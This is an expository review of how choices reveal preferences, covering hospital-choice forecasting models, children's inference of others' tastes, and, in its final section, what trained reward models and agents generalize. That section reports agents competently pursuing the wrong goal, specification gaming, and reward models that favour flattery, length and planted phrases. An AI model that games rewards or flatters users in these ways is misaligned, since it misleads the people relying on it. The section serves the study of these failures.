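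Raval and colleagues therefore let the dislike of travel vary randomly between patients in their simplest model with constants, which reduced the shortfall by 20 to 25 percent. The records from before the disasters did not supply the amount of variation, so a forecaster with no closures to learn from would have had to guess it. The researchers chose the amount that best fitted what happened after the closures. In a stricter version, they set it for each hospital using only the other closures, and the shortfall still fell by about 20 percent.

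Some patients may have chosen a doctor rather than a hospital. After NYU Langone closed, Lenox Hill Hospital took in its doctors, and 45 percent of the later admissions by NYU's regular doctors were there. The model that groups patients had forecast that Lenox Hill would take 7 percent of the displaced patients, but it took 20 percent. In the records, a patient who went to NYU because a trusted surgeon worked there would have looked the same as one who valued NYU itself. The researchers found no similar pattern for Bellevue or Coney Island, where most admissions by the hospitals' regular doctors stopped.

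Other explanations for the forecast errors fit the evidence less well. Five New York hospitals filled up after the storm, which should have made the forecasts for them too high, but the forecasts were too low for three and about right for two. Leaving out the most damaged neighbourhoods made the errors larger.

A hospital constant includes the hospital's reputation, equipment and surgeons as well as any attachment patients have to it, so the better results with constants do not show that patients are attached to particular hospitals. A weight on travel time can predict choices well if people hate sitting in traffic, but also if they want to stay close to their families. Closing a hospital changes which options are available but does not distinguish between these explanations.

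### When flexible models lose their advantage

Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices*, used the same six closures to compare a logit model with machine learning. This time they counted how often patients went to the hospital each model predicted.

The best machine-learning models were made of decision trees. A tree repeatedly splits patients by characteristics such as postcode, diagnosis and age until it has small groups of similar people, then predicts that a new patient will choose as the rest of their group did. A random forest averages the predictions of thousands of trees, each grown on a different random sample. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, giving more weight to patients whose choices earlier trees predicted wrongly.

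Both tree methods predicted 46 percent of choices after the disasters, compared with 40 percent for the logit and 29 percent for the simple rule that everyone goes to the area's most popular hospital. But many of these patients would never have used the closed hospital, so nothing had changed for them. The tree methods got 24 percent more choices right than the logit among groups in which fewer than 10 percent of patients had used the closed hospital, but only 12 percent more among groups in which more than 30 percent had used it.

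Sumter Regional had held half the local market. For the patients most affected, those with at least an even chance of having gone there, the ranking reversed and every machine-learning model did worse than the logit. The random forest was 1 percent worse and gradient boosting 4 to 5 percent worse. These margins are small and come from a single rural hospital, but the machine-learning models' lead over the logit also roughly halved among patients in New York and California who had previously stayed at a closed hospital.

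Raval and colleagues also combined all the models, looking for the weights that predicted choices best. The logit's weight was only 2 percent for choices made before the disasters, 9 percent for patients after the disasters, and 18 percent for the groups that had relied most on the closed hospital. At Sumter, it rose from 11 percent to around half.

For example, suppose 45 of a village's 50 patients used a hospital that has just closed. A tree that puts the village in its own group must base its forecast on the other five, who may have gone elsewhere for unusual reasons, such as a rare illness. The logit also uses data from every other village to estimate how travel time affects choices, so it can predict demand for a remaining hospital a short drive away even if hardly anyone from this village has ever been there.

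Requiring at least 100 patients per group instead of 10 did not improve the forest's predictions for the patients most affected, so small groups probably don't explain its errors. The researchers conclude by elimination that the logit's advantage comes from its assumption that distance matters through travel time. The difference in inputs may also explain it. The trees received patients' postcodes but not their travel times to each hospital, so they had to learn the effect of location separately for each place. A forest that also received travel times might have kept more of its lead.

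The trees learned which hospitals people from each place choose, while the logit learned something more abstract about why they choose them. Patterns specific to one place and one hospital predict choices very well as long as that hospital stays open. Attribute weights are less accurate during that time, but they still apply after it closes.

Raval and colleagues ran the usual test on held-out data, setting aside a random fifth of the earlier admissions. The ranking of models on these patients was a good guide to their average ranking after the disasters, but it did not predict the reversal at Sumter.

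### A car that was not yet on sale

Adding a new option also takes fewer assumptions in a logit than in a random forest. Raval and colleagues point out that an analyst adding a new hospital to the logit has to assume one constant for its quality, but with a random forest would have to guess the hospital's appeal to hundreds of groups in thousands of trees.

*Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 2004) uses a General Motors survey that asked recent car buyers what they would have bought if their chosen vehicle had not been available. Its model has a constant for each vehicle and weights on attributes that vary from household to household. When the weights depended only on recorded traits such as income, age and family size, the model reproduced people's second choices poorly. As with patients and travel, the recorded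 traits left much of the variation in taste unexplained.

With data from 1993, the full model predicted significant demand for luxury sport utility vehicles, which carmakers later introduced. It also predicted that General Motors would keep a substantial fraction of its Oldsmobile customers when it shut down the brand, because buyers' second choices tended to be very similar to their first. The luxury launches support the first prediction only loosely, since they show that carmakers expected buyers. Comparing predicted with actual sales would give much stronger evidence.

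The survey also lacked some of the information such a forecast needs. Second choices show which vehicles buyers regard as similar, but not how strongly buyers respond to price, because each vehicle had a single price in the data. Berry and colleagues had to use outside information for that. A vehicle that nobody has bought also has no constant, so forecasting its sales requires assuming how good it is in ways the attributes don't cover, as Train had to do for BART.

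### Joining foundation models to choice models

Recent work tries to combine the accuracy of flexible models with the structure of the logit. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice*, start from tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on large collections of data tables so that they can make predictions from a new table with very little setup. The researchers tried two of these models on 10,719 answers to hypothetical questions about travelling by train, car or Swissmetro, a high-speed Swiss line that was never built, and on a sample of 10,000 real trips in London.

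They also tested whether the predictions made economic sense by slightly raising the cost of one way of travelling and checking whether the predicted probability of choosing it fell. The table gives the results for Mitra, one of the foundation models, in percent.

| Model | Correct, Swiss data | Correct, London | Higher cost lowers probability, London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 63.7 | 69.8 | 100 |
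| Mitra | 77.7 | 74.2 | 50.8 |
| Mitra joined to the logit | 76.6 | 71.8 | 100 |

For almost half the London trips, raising the cost of an option did not make Mitra less likely to predict it. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mitra associates high cost with being chosen because expensive trips in the data tend to belong to richer travellers with strong preferences about how they travel. In the Swiss data, Mitra implied that travellers would typically pay 0.30 francs to save an hour, compared with about 80 francs for the logit and 50 to 100 francs in published estimates. Mitra predicted travellers' choices better than the logit did, but it would have badly misled a planner setting fares.

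To join the two models, the researchers give option $k$ the utility

$$V_k = V_k^{\text{logit}} + \alpha \log q_k + g_k(q)$$

Here $V_k^{\text{logit}}$ is an ordinary logit utility with its weights on time and cost forced to be negative. The list $q$ contains the foundation model's predicted probabilities for all the options, $q_k$ is the probability for option $k$, $\alpha$ is a learned number, and $g_k$ is a small neural network that makes further corrections. Training first fits the logit alone, then freezes it and trains only the correction.

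The order of training matters because, as the previous section described, value can move between attributes and constants without affecting the fit. When everything trains at once, the correction accounts for most of the fit and the weights on time and cost shrink towards zero. Freezing the logit prevents this, but fitting the attributes first is the engineers' decision, and the choices themselves don't show that it divides value correctly between the attributes and the correction.

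The design also guarantees the perfect score for responding to cost. The researchers hold $q$ fixed when they change a price, so the correction acts like an object-specific constant for each traveller and option, and the price affects predictions only through the logit's weights. If they ran the foundation model again at the new price, its correction could push the prediction the other way.

The method has not yet been tested on a changed set of options. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out choices among the same ways of travelling, the kind of test that did not reveal the problem at Sumter. If London opened a new tram line, a foundation model trained on the old trips would have no $q_k$ for it. The planner could still use the logit's weights on time and cost, but would have to choose a constant for the tram by hand.

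## How children and adults infer what another person values

Someone who picks up a toothbrush at a bathroom sink almost certainly wants that particular brush, while someone who takes one off a shop shelf would be happy with any other of the same type. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, use this example to show how easily adults infer the level of abstraction at which another person values something, often from a single action. The action alone doesn't determine the level, so people must be adding assumptions. Those assumptions are evidence about the prior (the beliefs a learner has before it sees any choices) that an artificial learner would need to generalize as people do.

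### Twelve-month-olds watching a reach

Spaepen and Spelke tested whether infants who see someone reach for a toy think she wants that particular object, any object of a narrow kind such as dump trucks, or any object of a broad kind such as trucks. In the basic procedure, an actor reached for the same one of two toys until the infant lost interest, usually after seven or eight reaches. The toys were then swapped, and the actor reached either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so an infant who thinks the actor wants the first toy should look longer when she reaches for the other one.

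The researchers used a white male doll, a black female doll, a red tow truck and an orange dump truck.

| Experiment | Infants | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | A doll and a truck, which swapped places | Looked longer at a reach for the other toy |
| 2 | 16 | The same, but with a new doll and a new truck after the swap | Looked longer at a reach for the other kind, about as strongly as in experiment 1 |
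| 3 | 12 | No actor; two identical toys, then one of them next to a different toy of its kind | Looked longer at the different toy |
| 4 | 20 | Two different dolls or two different trucks, behind a screen between reaches | No reliable difference |
| 5 | 16 | Two dolls that stayed in view as they changed places | No reliable difference |
| 6 | 16 | Two trucks that stayed in view as they changed places | No reliable difference |

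In experiment 2 the original doll was gone, but infants who had seen the actor reach for it still expected her to reach for a doll. Experiment 3 showed that infants could tell the two dolls apart and the two trucks apart. In experiment 4, infants who thought the actor wanted one particular truck should have looked longer when she reached for the other, but they looked equally long at both reaches. They might have lost track of which truck was which behind the screen. Experiments 5 and 6 removed that difficulty, and the result was the same. This surprised Spaepen and Spelke because infants normally rely on continuous movement to follow an object.

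The infants therefore seem to have taken the goal to be "a doll" or "a truck", or something broader. A truck differs from a doll in many ways, so these experiments can't show whether an infant would have accepted a boat or even a chair as an equally good goal.

The evidence against narrower readings is weaker because it consists of null results from small groups, and because every reach before the swap went to the same place. Spaepen and Spelke suggest that infants might form a narrower reading if the toys changed places between reaches. They expect that adults watching experiment 4 would conclude that the actor wanted that particular truck, since she kept passing over another one, but they did not test adults.

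They also suggest why a broad reading may be a good starting point. Infants see most actions only once, and an infant who remembers "he uses a toothbrush to brush his teeth" can use that memory whenever the same person picks up any toothbrush. A memory about one particular brush would apply in fewer situations.

### Five red discs

By the age of three, children take into account what a person could have chosen instead. Tamar Kushnir, Fei Xu and Henry Wellman showed this in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (2010). Three- and four-year-olds watched a puppet called Squirrel take five red discs from a box. Depending on the child, discs made up 100, 50 or 18 percent of the toys in the box, and any others were blue flowers. Each child then saw a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and gave Squirrel the one they thought he liked. Each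 child did this twice, with different toys each time, so guessing would match the toy Squirrel had taken 0.67 times out of 2 on average. Children picked that toy an average of 0.96 times when it made up 100 percent of the box, 1.29 times when it made up 50 percent and 1.67 times when it made up 18 percent.

Squirrel did the same thing each time, so the difference comes from the boxes. A puppet picking at random would get five discs from the first box every time, from the second about once in 32 tries, and from the third about once in 4,700.

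Toddlers aged 18 to 24 months made a similar inference in another experiment by the same researchers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. An adult took five toys of one type from a box and played with them happily. That type made up either 18 or 82 percent of the box. The toddlers concluded that the adult preferred those toys when they were scarce, but not when they were common. Someone picking at random would take five of the common toy 37 percent of the time, so that choice is weak evidence of a preference.

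### A model from econometrics

Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, explain these results with McFadden's model of choice. The child assumes that the utility of an object to another person is the sum of the utilities of its attributes, and that the person follows the logit choice rule. Before seeing any choices, the child treats each attribute's weight as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If $w$ is the list of weights, Bayes' rule then gives

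$$P(w \mid \text{choices}) \propto P(w) \prod_t P(\text{choice}_t \mid w)$$

where the product runs over the choices the child has seen. Suppose discs make up a share $f$ of the box and Squirrel's weight on discs exceeds his weight on flowers by $d$. The probability that he takes a disc is

$$\frac{f e^d}{f e^d + 1 - f}$$

When $f = 1$, this equals 1 for any value of $d$, so the child learns nothing from watching him. The smaller $f$ is, the larger $d$ must be to make five discs in a row likely.

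The table shows this calculation for $\sigma^2 = 2$. To keep it short, it uses only the most probable weights, whereas Lucas and colleagues average over all possible weights.

| Discs in the box | Weight on discs | Weight on flowers | Predicted picks out of 2 | Children's picks out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 1.6 | −1.6 | 1.60 | 1.67 |

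The full calculation also fits well. *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, an earlier account of the model by Lucas and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.93 between the model's predictions and the children's picks. The match is poorest for the 100 percent box, where the children's picks did not differ reliably from guessing. If this mismatch is real, children may have reasoned that Squirrel could have left the discs alone and done something else.

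The model also implies that children infer how strong a preference is, not only whether there is one. Lucas and colleagues describe an experiment by Hu and others in which a puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet never chose between A and B. Of 31 preschoolers, 86 percent inferred that the puppet preferred A, although it had chosen B more often. The logit rule gives the same answer because, under that rule, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference.

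Adults reason in much the same way. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked people to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for a particular item. A model that works backwards from choices to preferences predicted the participants' inferences.

However, the model's good fit to Kushnir's data is little evidence about the level of abstraction at which children generalize. Lucas and colleagues gave each type of toy a single attribute of its own, so in effect the model had separate constants for red discs, blue flowers and yellow cylinders. A child who thought that Squirrel liked red things, round things or discs would have handed him the same toy. Offering a red flower and a blue disc would help distinguish these possibilities. Lucas and colleagues predict that a child who sees someone choose a variety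 of red objects will infer that the person likes red, but they had not yet tested this.

### From toys to books and food

Christine Fawcett and Lori Markson tested how far two-year-olds generalize another person's preferences. In each of four rounds, two women each brought out an object, such as a toy, and each liked her own object and disliked the other's. The experimenters had given one woman the objects that children would find more interesting, so her tastes usually matched the child's. Both women then looked at new objects hidden in containers, and the child chose one container. When each woman called her hidden object her favourite, children tended to choose the one belonging to the woman who shared their tastes. They did this for new toys and for books, but their choices followed no clear pattern when the new category was distant from the first, such as food after television shows.

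Lucas and colleagues explain this by dividing the attributes of objects into two kinds. Some occur in only one category, as squeaking might in toys, and others occur in several, as bright pictures might on both toys and books. From the first four rounds, the child learns how much weight each woman gives to each attribute. If a woman then calls a hidden toy her favourite, it probably has the attributes she likes, and the child can work out whether they will like it too. If the hidden object is a book, only the attributes that books share with toys help. If two categories share no attributes, the child can't learn anything about the woman's taste in one from her taste in the other.

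The model's predictions for toys and books correlated at 0.88 with children's choices when it used 12 attributes, four specific to each of the two categories and four shared between them. Using 30 attributes lowered the correlation only to 0.85. Simpler explanations fit the children's choices less well. If children just associated the woman who shared their tastes with nice things, they would also have favoured her container when she said she disliked what was in it, but they did not.

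On this account, a preference generalizes to whatever shares the attributes it is based on. But Lucas and colleagues decided in advance which attributes the categories share. The children must already have known something about this, since the four rounds with toys contained no information about what toys have in common with books.

Children also have to decide whether a preference generalizes from one person to another. In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand for food. Only 12.5 percent of the 14-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 69 percent of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues suggest that younger children start with the simpler hypothesis that everybody likes the same things, and give it up once they have seen enough disagreement. By preschool age, children take one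 person's choices to show only that person's taste. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, however, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues found that seeing two people make the same choice changes this inference.

An artificial learner could treat objects similarly, starting with kinds and adding a constant for a single object only when the kinds fail to explain someone's choices. But it should not copy every human assumption. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), people chose between pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person, and predicted what others would choose. They started out expecting others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choices showed the opposite.

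### The size principle

Children face a similar problem when they learn words. If a parent points at a Dalmatian called Max and says "dog", the word could mean Max, Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, propose that learners prefer the smallest hypothesis that covers the examples, and that this preference grows with each example. If the examples are a random sample of the things a word applies to, then

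$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^n$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis that covers all $n$ examples and size($h$) is the number of things it covers. A hypothesis that fails to cover an example has probability 0. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

Suppose a town has 100 dogs, of which 20 are Dalmatians, and a child hears someone call one of the Dalmatians a "fep". Before the example, the child thinks "fep" is 20 times as likely to mean dogs as Dalmatians, because common words usually name broader kinds. The example is five times as probable if the word means Dalmatians, so the odds fall to 4 to 1 in favour of dogs. Four Dalmatian examples would multiply the original odds by $5^4 = 625$, making them about 31 to 1 in favour of Dalmatians. All four examples are consistent with "dogs", but a random sample of four dogs is unlikely to be all Dalmatians. If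 the examples had been a Labrador, a golden retriever, a poodle and a basset hound, the child would have ruled out Dalmatians and become more confident in "dogs" over "animals".

The prior is essential to generalization. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner that gave equal prior probability to every possible set of objects would always favour the set containing just the examples it had seen, so it would never generalize.

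### Choices from a limited set

The size principle gives absurd results when applied directly to Ana's mornings. The smallest hypothesis is "this very mug", which covers one object. If the world contains a million ceramic mugs, five mornings with the green mug would favour "this very mug" over "ceramic mugs" by a factor of $10^{30}$. But Ana had only two mugs to choose from, and only one was ceramic, so someone who wanted any ceramic mug would have made the same choices.

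For choices, what matters is how many of the available options a hypothesis covers. Suppose Ana always takes something she values and has no preference among the options that qualify. Then

$$P(\text{choices} \mid h) = \prod_t \frac{1}{|h \cap C_t|}$$

where $C_t$ is the choice set on occasion $t$ and $|h \cap C_t|$ is the number of options in it that $h$ covers. The table compares a narrow and a broad hypothesis after five choices that fit both.

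| Choice set | Options the narrow hypothesis covers | Options the broad hypothesis covers | Factor in favour of the narrow one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's two mugs | Green: 1 | Ceramic: 1 | 1 |
| The same with a white ceramic mug added | Green: 1 | Ceramic: 2 | 32 |
| Squirrel's 100% box | Discs: 38 | Any toy: 38 | 1 |
| Squirrel's 50% box | Discs: 19 | Any toy: 38 | 32 |
| Squirrel's 18% box | Discs: 7 | Any toy: 38 | About 4,700 |

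Kushnir's experiment is therefore an example of the size principle applied to the contents of a box. The children's choices depended on what the box contained rather than on how common red discs are in general.

Real choices are noisier than this. Suppose Ana also owns the white ceramic mug, and the attribute she cares about is worth 2 units of utility. Under the logit rule, she takes the green mug 79 percent of the time if she likes green and 47 percent if she likes ceramic. Each morning she takes the green mug therefore favours "green" over "ceramic" by a factor of 1.7, and five such mornings favour it by a factor of 13 instead of 32.

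The formula also assumes that each choice is independent. In Spaepen and Spelke's fourth experiment, eight reaches for the same one of two trucks would favour "that truck" over "any truck" by a factor of $2^8 = 256$, which fits how they expect adults to interpret the reaches. But an actor who wanted any truck might have reached to the same side each time out of habit. In that case, eight reaches provide little more evidence than one, and the infants' broad interpretation was reasonable.

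### Showing and telling

The original size principle suits teaching better, because a teacher can pick examples to represent what they mean. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who simply moved through a grid of tiles with people who did so to show someone else which coloured tiles were safe. Those who were showing visited a greater variety of coloured tiles and revisited places an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A learner that treated this as ordinary behaviour might wrongly infer that people value retracing their steps.

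Teachers can also name an attribute directly in words. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested what happens when teacher and learner don't perceive the same attributes. Learners had eight seconds per round to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes. Circles added points, squares took them away and triangles were worth nothing. Colour determined how many points a circle or square added or took away, and for half the players pink circles were worth the most. All teachers saw what each object was worth, but only some could also see its shape and colour. After each round, the teacher either sent messages or played the round again while the learner watched.

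| Condition | Average score after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Player who could see the values, no teacher | 168 |
| Messages, teacher saw shapes and colours | 100 |
| Demonstrations, teacher saw shapes and colours | 98 |
| Demonstrations, teacher saw only values | 105 |
| Messages, teacher saw only values | 59 |
| Player who saw only shapes and colours, no teacher | 59 |

Teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours wrote messages about particular objects and places, such as the top left corner, and their learners did no better than people without a teacher. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not teachers could see these features, since a teacher can collect valuable objects without knowing what they look like to the learner.

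When a teacher collects a pink circle, a learner can't tell from that choice alone whether the colour, the shape or the combination matters. Sumers and colleagues used a logit model to estimate how much weight each learner put on colours, shapes and combinations of the two. Learners who watched demonstrations put more weight on circles in general. Only those who received messages from a teacher who saw the shapes and colours gave enough weight to the combination "pink circle".

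*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) then varied how complicated the rule was. Among 208 pairs of players, messages and demonstrations both worked when the rule involved one attribute, but messages worked better when it combined several. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to infer simpler rules than the true one, though this effect was weak. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, hiding the attributes from teachers again made messages, but not demonstrations, less effective.

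Someone training a reward model often doesn't know which features the network has learned, so they are in the position of the teacher who sees only values. They can say "ceramic", but the word helps only if the learner can connect it to something it perceives. Showing the learner good choices avoids this problem, but the learner then has to find the right level of abstraction by itself, and people in that position tend to settle on a rule that is too simple.

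### Attachment to one object

These experiments don't establish whether people can infer from someone's choices that they are attached to a particular object. The children in Kushnir's study gave Squirrel a red disc, but never had to choose between a disc he had already played with and an identical one. Lucas and colleagues assume that preferences apply to categories or attributes and not just to single objects, and their model has no term for a bond with one disc. The players in Sumers and colleagues' study had no reason to prefer one pink circle to another of equal value.

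The infants in Spaepen and Spelke's study could have interpreted the actor's goal as one particular toy, but apparently didn't. However, the actor had no known history with the toy, so the infants had little reason to suspect an attachment. Children's refusal to accept duplicates of their own blankets shows that they form attachments to particular objects by about age three, but not that they recognize such attachments in others.

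A variation on Squirrel's box could test this. Suppose the box contains seven identical discs. Squirrel takes one, plays with it and puts it back, and the experimenter stirs the box in full view before he chooses again. He chooses five times and picks the same disc each time. If any disc would do, the chance that his last four picks match his first is $(1/7)^4$, or 1 in 2,401. A child who had kept track of the disc could then hand him either that one or another. If children chose that disc only when its history gave Squirrel a reason to care about it, they would be using more than the pattern of his choices.

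Adults clearly do this with the toothbrush at the sink. They need to see only one reach because they already know that people keep their own toothbrushes and don't like sharing them. In the model with partly free constants, this knowledge corresponds to a large prior variance $t^2$ for the brush at the sink and a small one for the brush on the shop shelf. A learner that used the same $t^2$ for both would be wrong about at least one of them, because it lacks knowledge about toothbrushes and bathrooms that it could not get from watching one person reach for one brush.

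## What trained reward models and agents generalize

Trained systems also generalize according to one interpretation when their training fits several, and researchers can find out which by testing them on unfamiliar cases. This is fairly direct with a reward model, because it scores every option. An agent produces only actions, so researchers have to infer its goal from what it does when it could pursue more than one.

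Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar cases, even though its training reward was correct. The forum post *Reward Function Design* distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which the reward function itself rewards behaviour its designers didn't want. The post's clearest example is a person who avoids a drug for fear of addiction. That person acts on learned values, even though the brain's reward system would favour taking the drug.

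In the best-known artificial example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

### Agents that look for a red cross

Jason Brown and Edward Young trained 298 much simpler agents for *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each was a small neural network that received one overhead image of a maze at a time. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other move. The maze changed between episodes but each agent's goal stayed the same, so one agent always had to find a red cross and another a blue diamond. The first agent would have earned the same reward whether it had learned to seek crosses, red things or only red crosses.

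Brown and Young trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three goal colours and four goal shapes. They trained copies of each on a second goal, which gave another 96. For the remaining 190, the training mazes could also contain a second object that was worth nothing. To test an agent, they put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either, over 100 episodes. They used all 276 possible pairs of the 24 test objects, which included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

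Although nothing in training determined what an agent should do with most of these pairs, one score per object predicted most of its choices. Brown and Young used the logit rule to fit the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs, then predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.7 percent of the time.

The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, but a model that scores each object separately can't show whether the agents valued whole objects or their attributes. Brown and Young also measured how far predicted outcomes were from observed ones. Treating every outcome as equally likely gave an error of 0.368, and fitting 24 object scores per agent cut it to 0.092. Fitting only ten values per agent, one for each colour and shape, cut it to 0.125, which is 88 percent of the improvement from object scores. So these agents mostly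 valued attributes, with some extra liking or dislike for particular combinations.

Shape usually outweighed colour, but not for every shape. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

### Predicting what an agent will value

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. They call their method latent policy gradients, and it works like this:

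1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten features (four colours and six shapes), with a 1 for the colour and shape it has and a 0 for the others.
2. Represent the agent by ten numbers $w$, in place of the 4.8 million parameters of its network. The value of an object is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$, where the table $S$ controls how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the value of others.
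3. Turn values into behaviour with the logit rule, giving "reach neither object" a value of 0.
4. Simulate each stage of training by adjusting $w$ in small steps so that the simulated agent reaches its goal more often. A bonus for randomness, scaled by a number $\tau$, keeps it from becoming perfect. A second stage starts from the $w$ that the first one produced.
5. Compare the predicted choices with the real ones, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the error. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted numbers.

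When the goal is the only object in the maze and the simulated training runs until it stops changing anything, step 4 has an exact solution. Training on a goal $g$ changes the value of any object $o$ by

$$\Delta v(o) = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v(g)\right) \frac{\phi_o \cdot M \phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot M \phi_g}, \qquad M = SS^{\top}$$

The bracketed term is the value the goal still lacks, where $v(g)$ is its value before this stage. The fraction measures how similar $o$ is to the goal. The diagonal entries of $M$ show how strongly each feature drives learning: 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the goal's value ends at 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches the goal 81 percent of the time.

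The next table applies this formula to four training histories, using the fitted $M$ and starting every value at 0 for simplicity.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The first two rows match what the agents did. The formula divides credit between colour and shape much as the learner with partly free constants divided it between an attribute and an object, with the diagonal entries of $M$ serving as the prior variances. Nobody chose this prior, which comes from the design of the network.

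In the third row, diamonds keep their value through a second stage that has no diamonds. Real agents behaved similarly. One that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. Crosses also gain much less value in the third row than in the first, because red had already gained value and provided part of the total for the new goal. Psychologists call this blocking in animals. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The last two rows differ only in the order of the goals, and crosses end up worth more than twice as much when they come first.

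The method's error over all the agents was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal and 0.153 for a version that left out the order of the training stages. Order therefore matters little on average, though it matters a lot for some pairs of goals. When Brown and Young fitted the method to agents with one stage of training and used it on agents with two, the error was 0.185, about half the error from treating all outcomes as equally likely.

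These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one run per agent. The agents used convolutional networks, which tend to classify images by shape, and another design might favour colour. The objects had only a colour and a shape, which suits a model that adds up attributes.

### Attributes that merely accompany quality

An agent's mistakes about unfamiliar cases may be temporary if its training continues. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of a brain whose reward system penalizes only spiders that are in view. A person may at first also fear a spider they know is behind the sofa, but they will learn not to, because no penalty ever follows. The fear lasts only if the reward system itself generalizes from visible spiders to suspected ones. A reward model supplies the rewards when a chatbot is trained, so if it scores long answers too highly, further training of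 the chatbot won't correct the mistake.

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes two ways in which training on comparisons gives weight to the wrong attribute. The attribute may predict the winner directly, as when labellers pick the longer answer more often than not. Or it may correlate with something they value, such as thoroughness, and receive some of the weight that thoroughness should get. Both problems depend on how people collected the comparisons, so collecting more in the same way doesn't help, for the reasons given in the section on identification.

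In 2022, Jeremy Tien and colleagues systematically studied causal confusion in learned rewards, which means mistaking something that accompanies a cause for the cause itself. In simulated control tasks, the learned rewards predicted held-out preferences almost perfectly but produced poor behaviour when an agent optimized them. Irrelevant attributes, noisy preferences and partly hidden states all made the problem worse.

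*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for chatbots on five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each attribute, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the attribute, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing two rewritten versions keeps the marks of rewriting from favouring one of them. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

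Four reward models and three language models acting as judges disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39 percent of pairs. The reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Having more of the tested attribute correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The language models preferred the flattering version 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

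The reward models' training data contained only a mild version of some of these tendencies. When only one of two answers used jargon, labellers had picked it 54 percent of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they had picked it 66 percent of the time. But people shown the rewritten pairs liked lists about as often as the reward models did, so people may really prefer lists. Researchers who call an attribute spurious are making a claim about what people value, and they are sometimes wrong.

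### When the accompanying attribute changes sides

Reward models can do well on ordinary tests and still fail when an attribute that usually accompanies good answers no longer does. *reWordBench* (2025) changes the inputs of a standard test in ways that preserve their meaning or the ranking of the answers. Changing only the format of answers to maths problems cut one model's accuracy from over 95 percent to 73 percent, and other changes often pushed models' accuracy below chance.

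Planting an attribute gives researchers more control, because they know exactly how strongly it accompanies the better answer. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) varied this strength between training and testing. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model was right 47 percent of the time when the planted attribute was agreement with the user, and 31 percent when it was a concept mentioned in the text. A model that scored answers at random was right 49 percent of the time. Since 31 percent is well below that, the ordinary model must have learned the concept and relied on it even when it favored the worse answer.

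Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80 percent of chosen answers and 20 percent of rejected ones. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, the chosen answer has it in 94 percent of the training pairs where only one answer does. In testing, the phrase appeared on 30 percent of both the better and the worse answers.

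| Reward model | Similar data, no phrase | Similar data, with phrase | New datasets, no phrase | New datasets, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| CausalRM | 72.3 | 70.6 | 62.3 | 61.2 |

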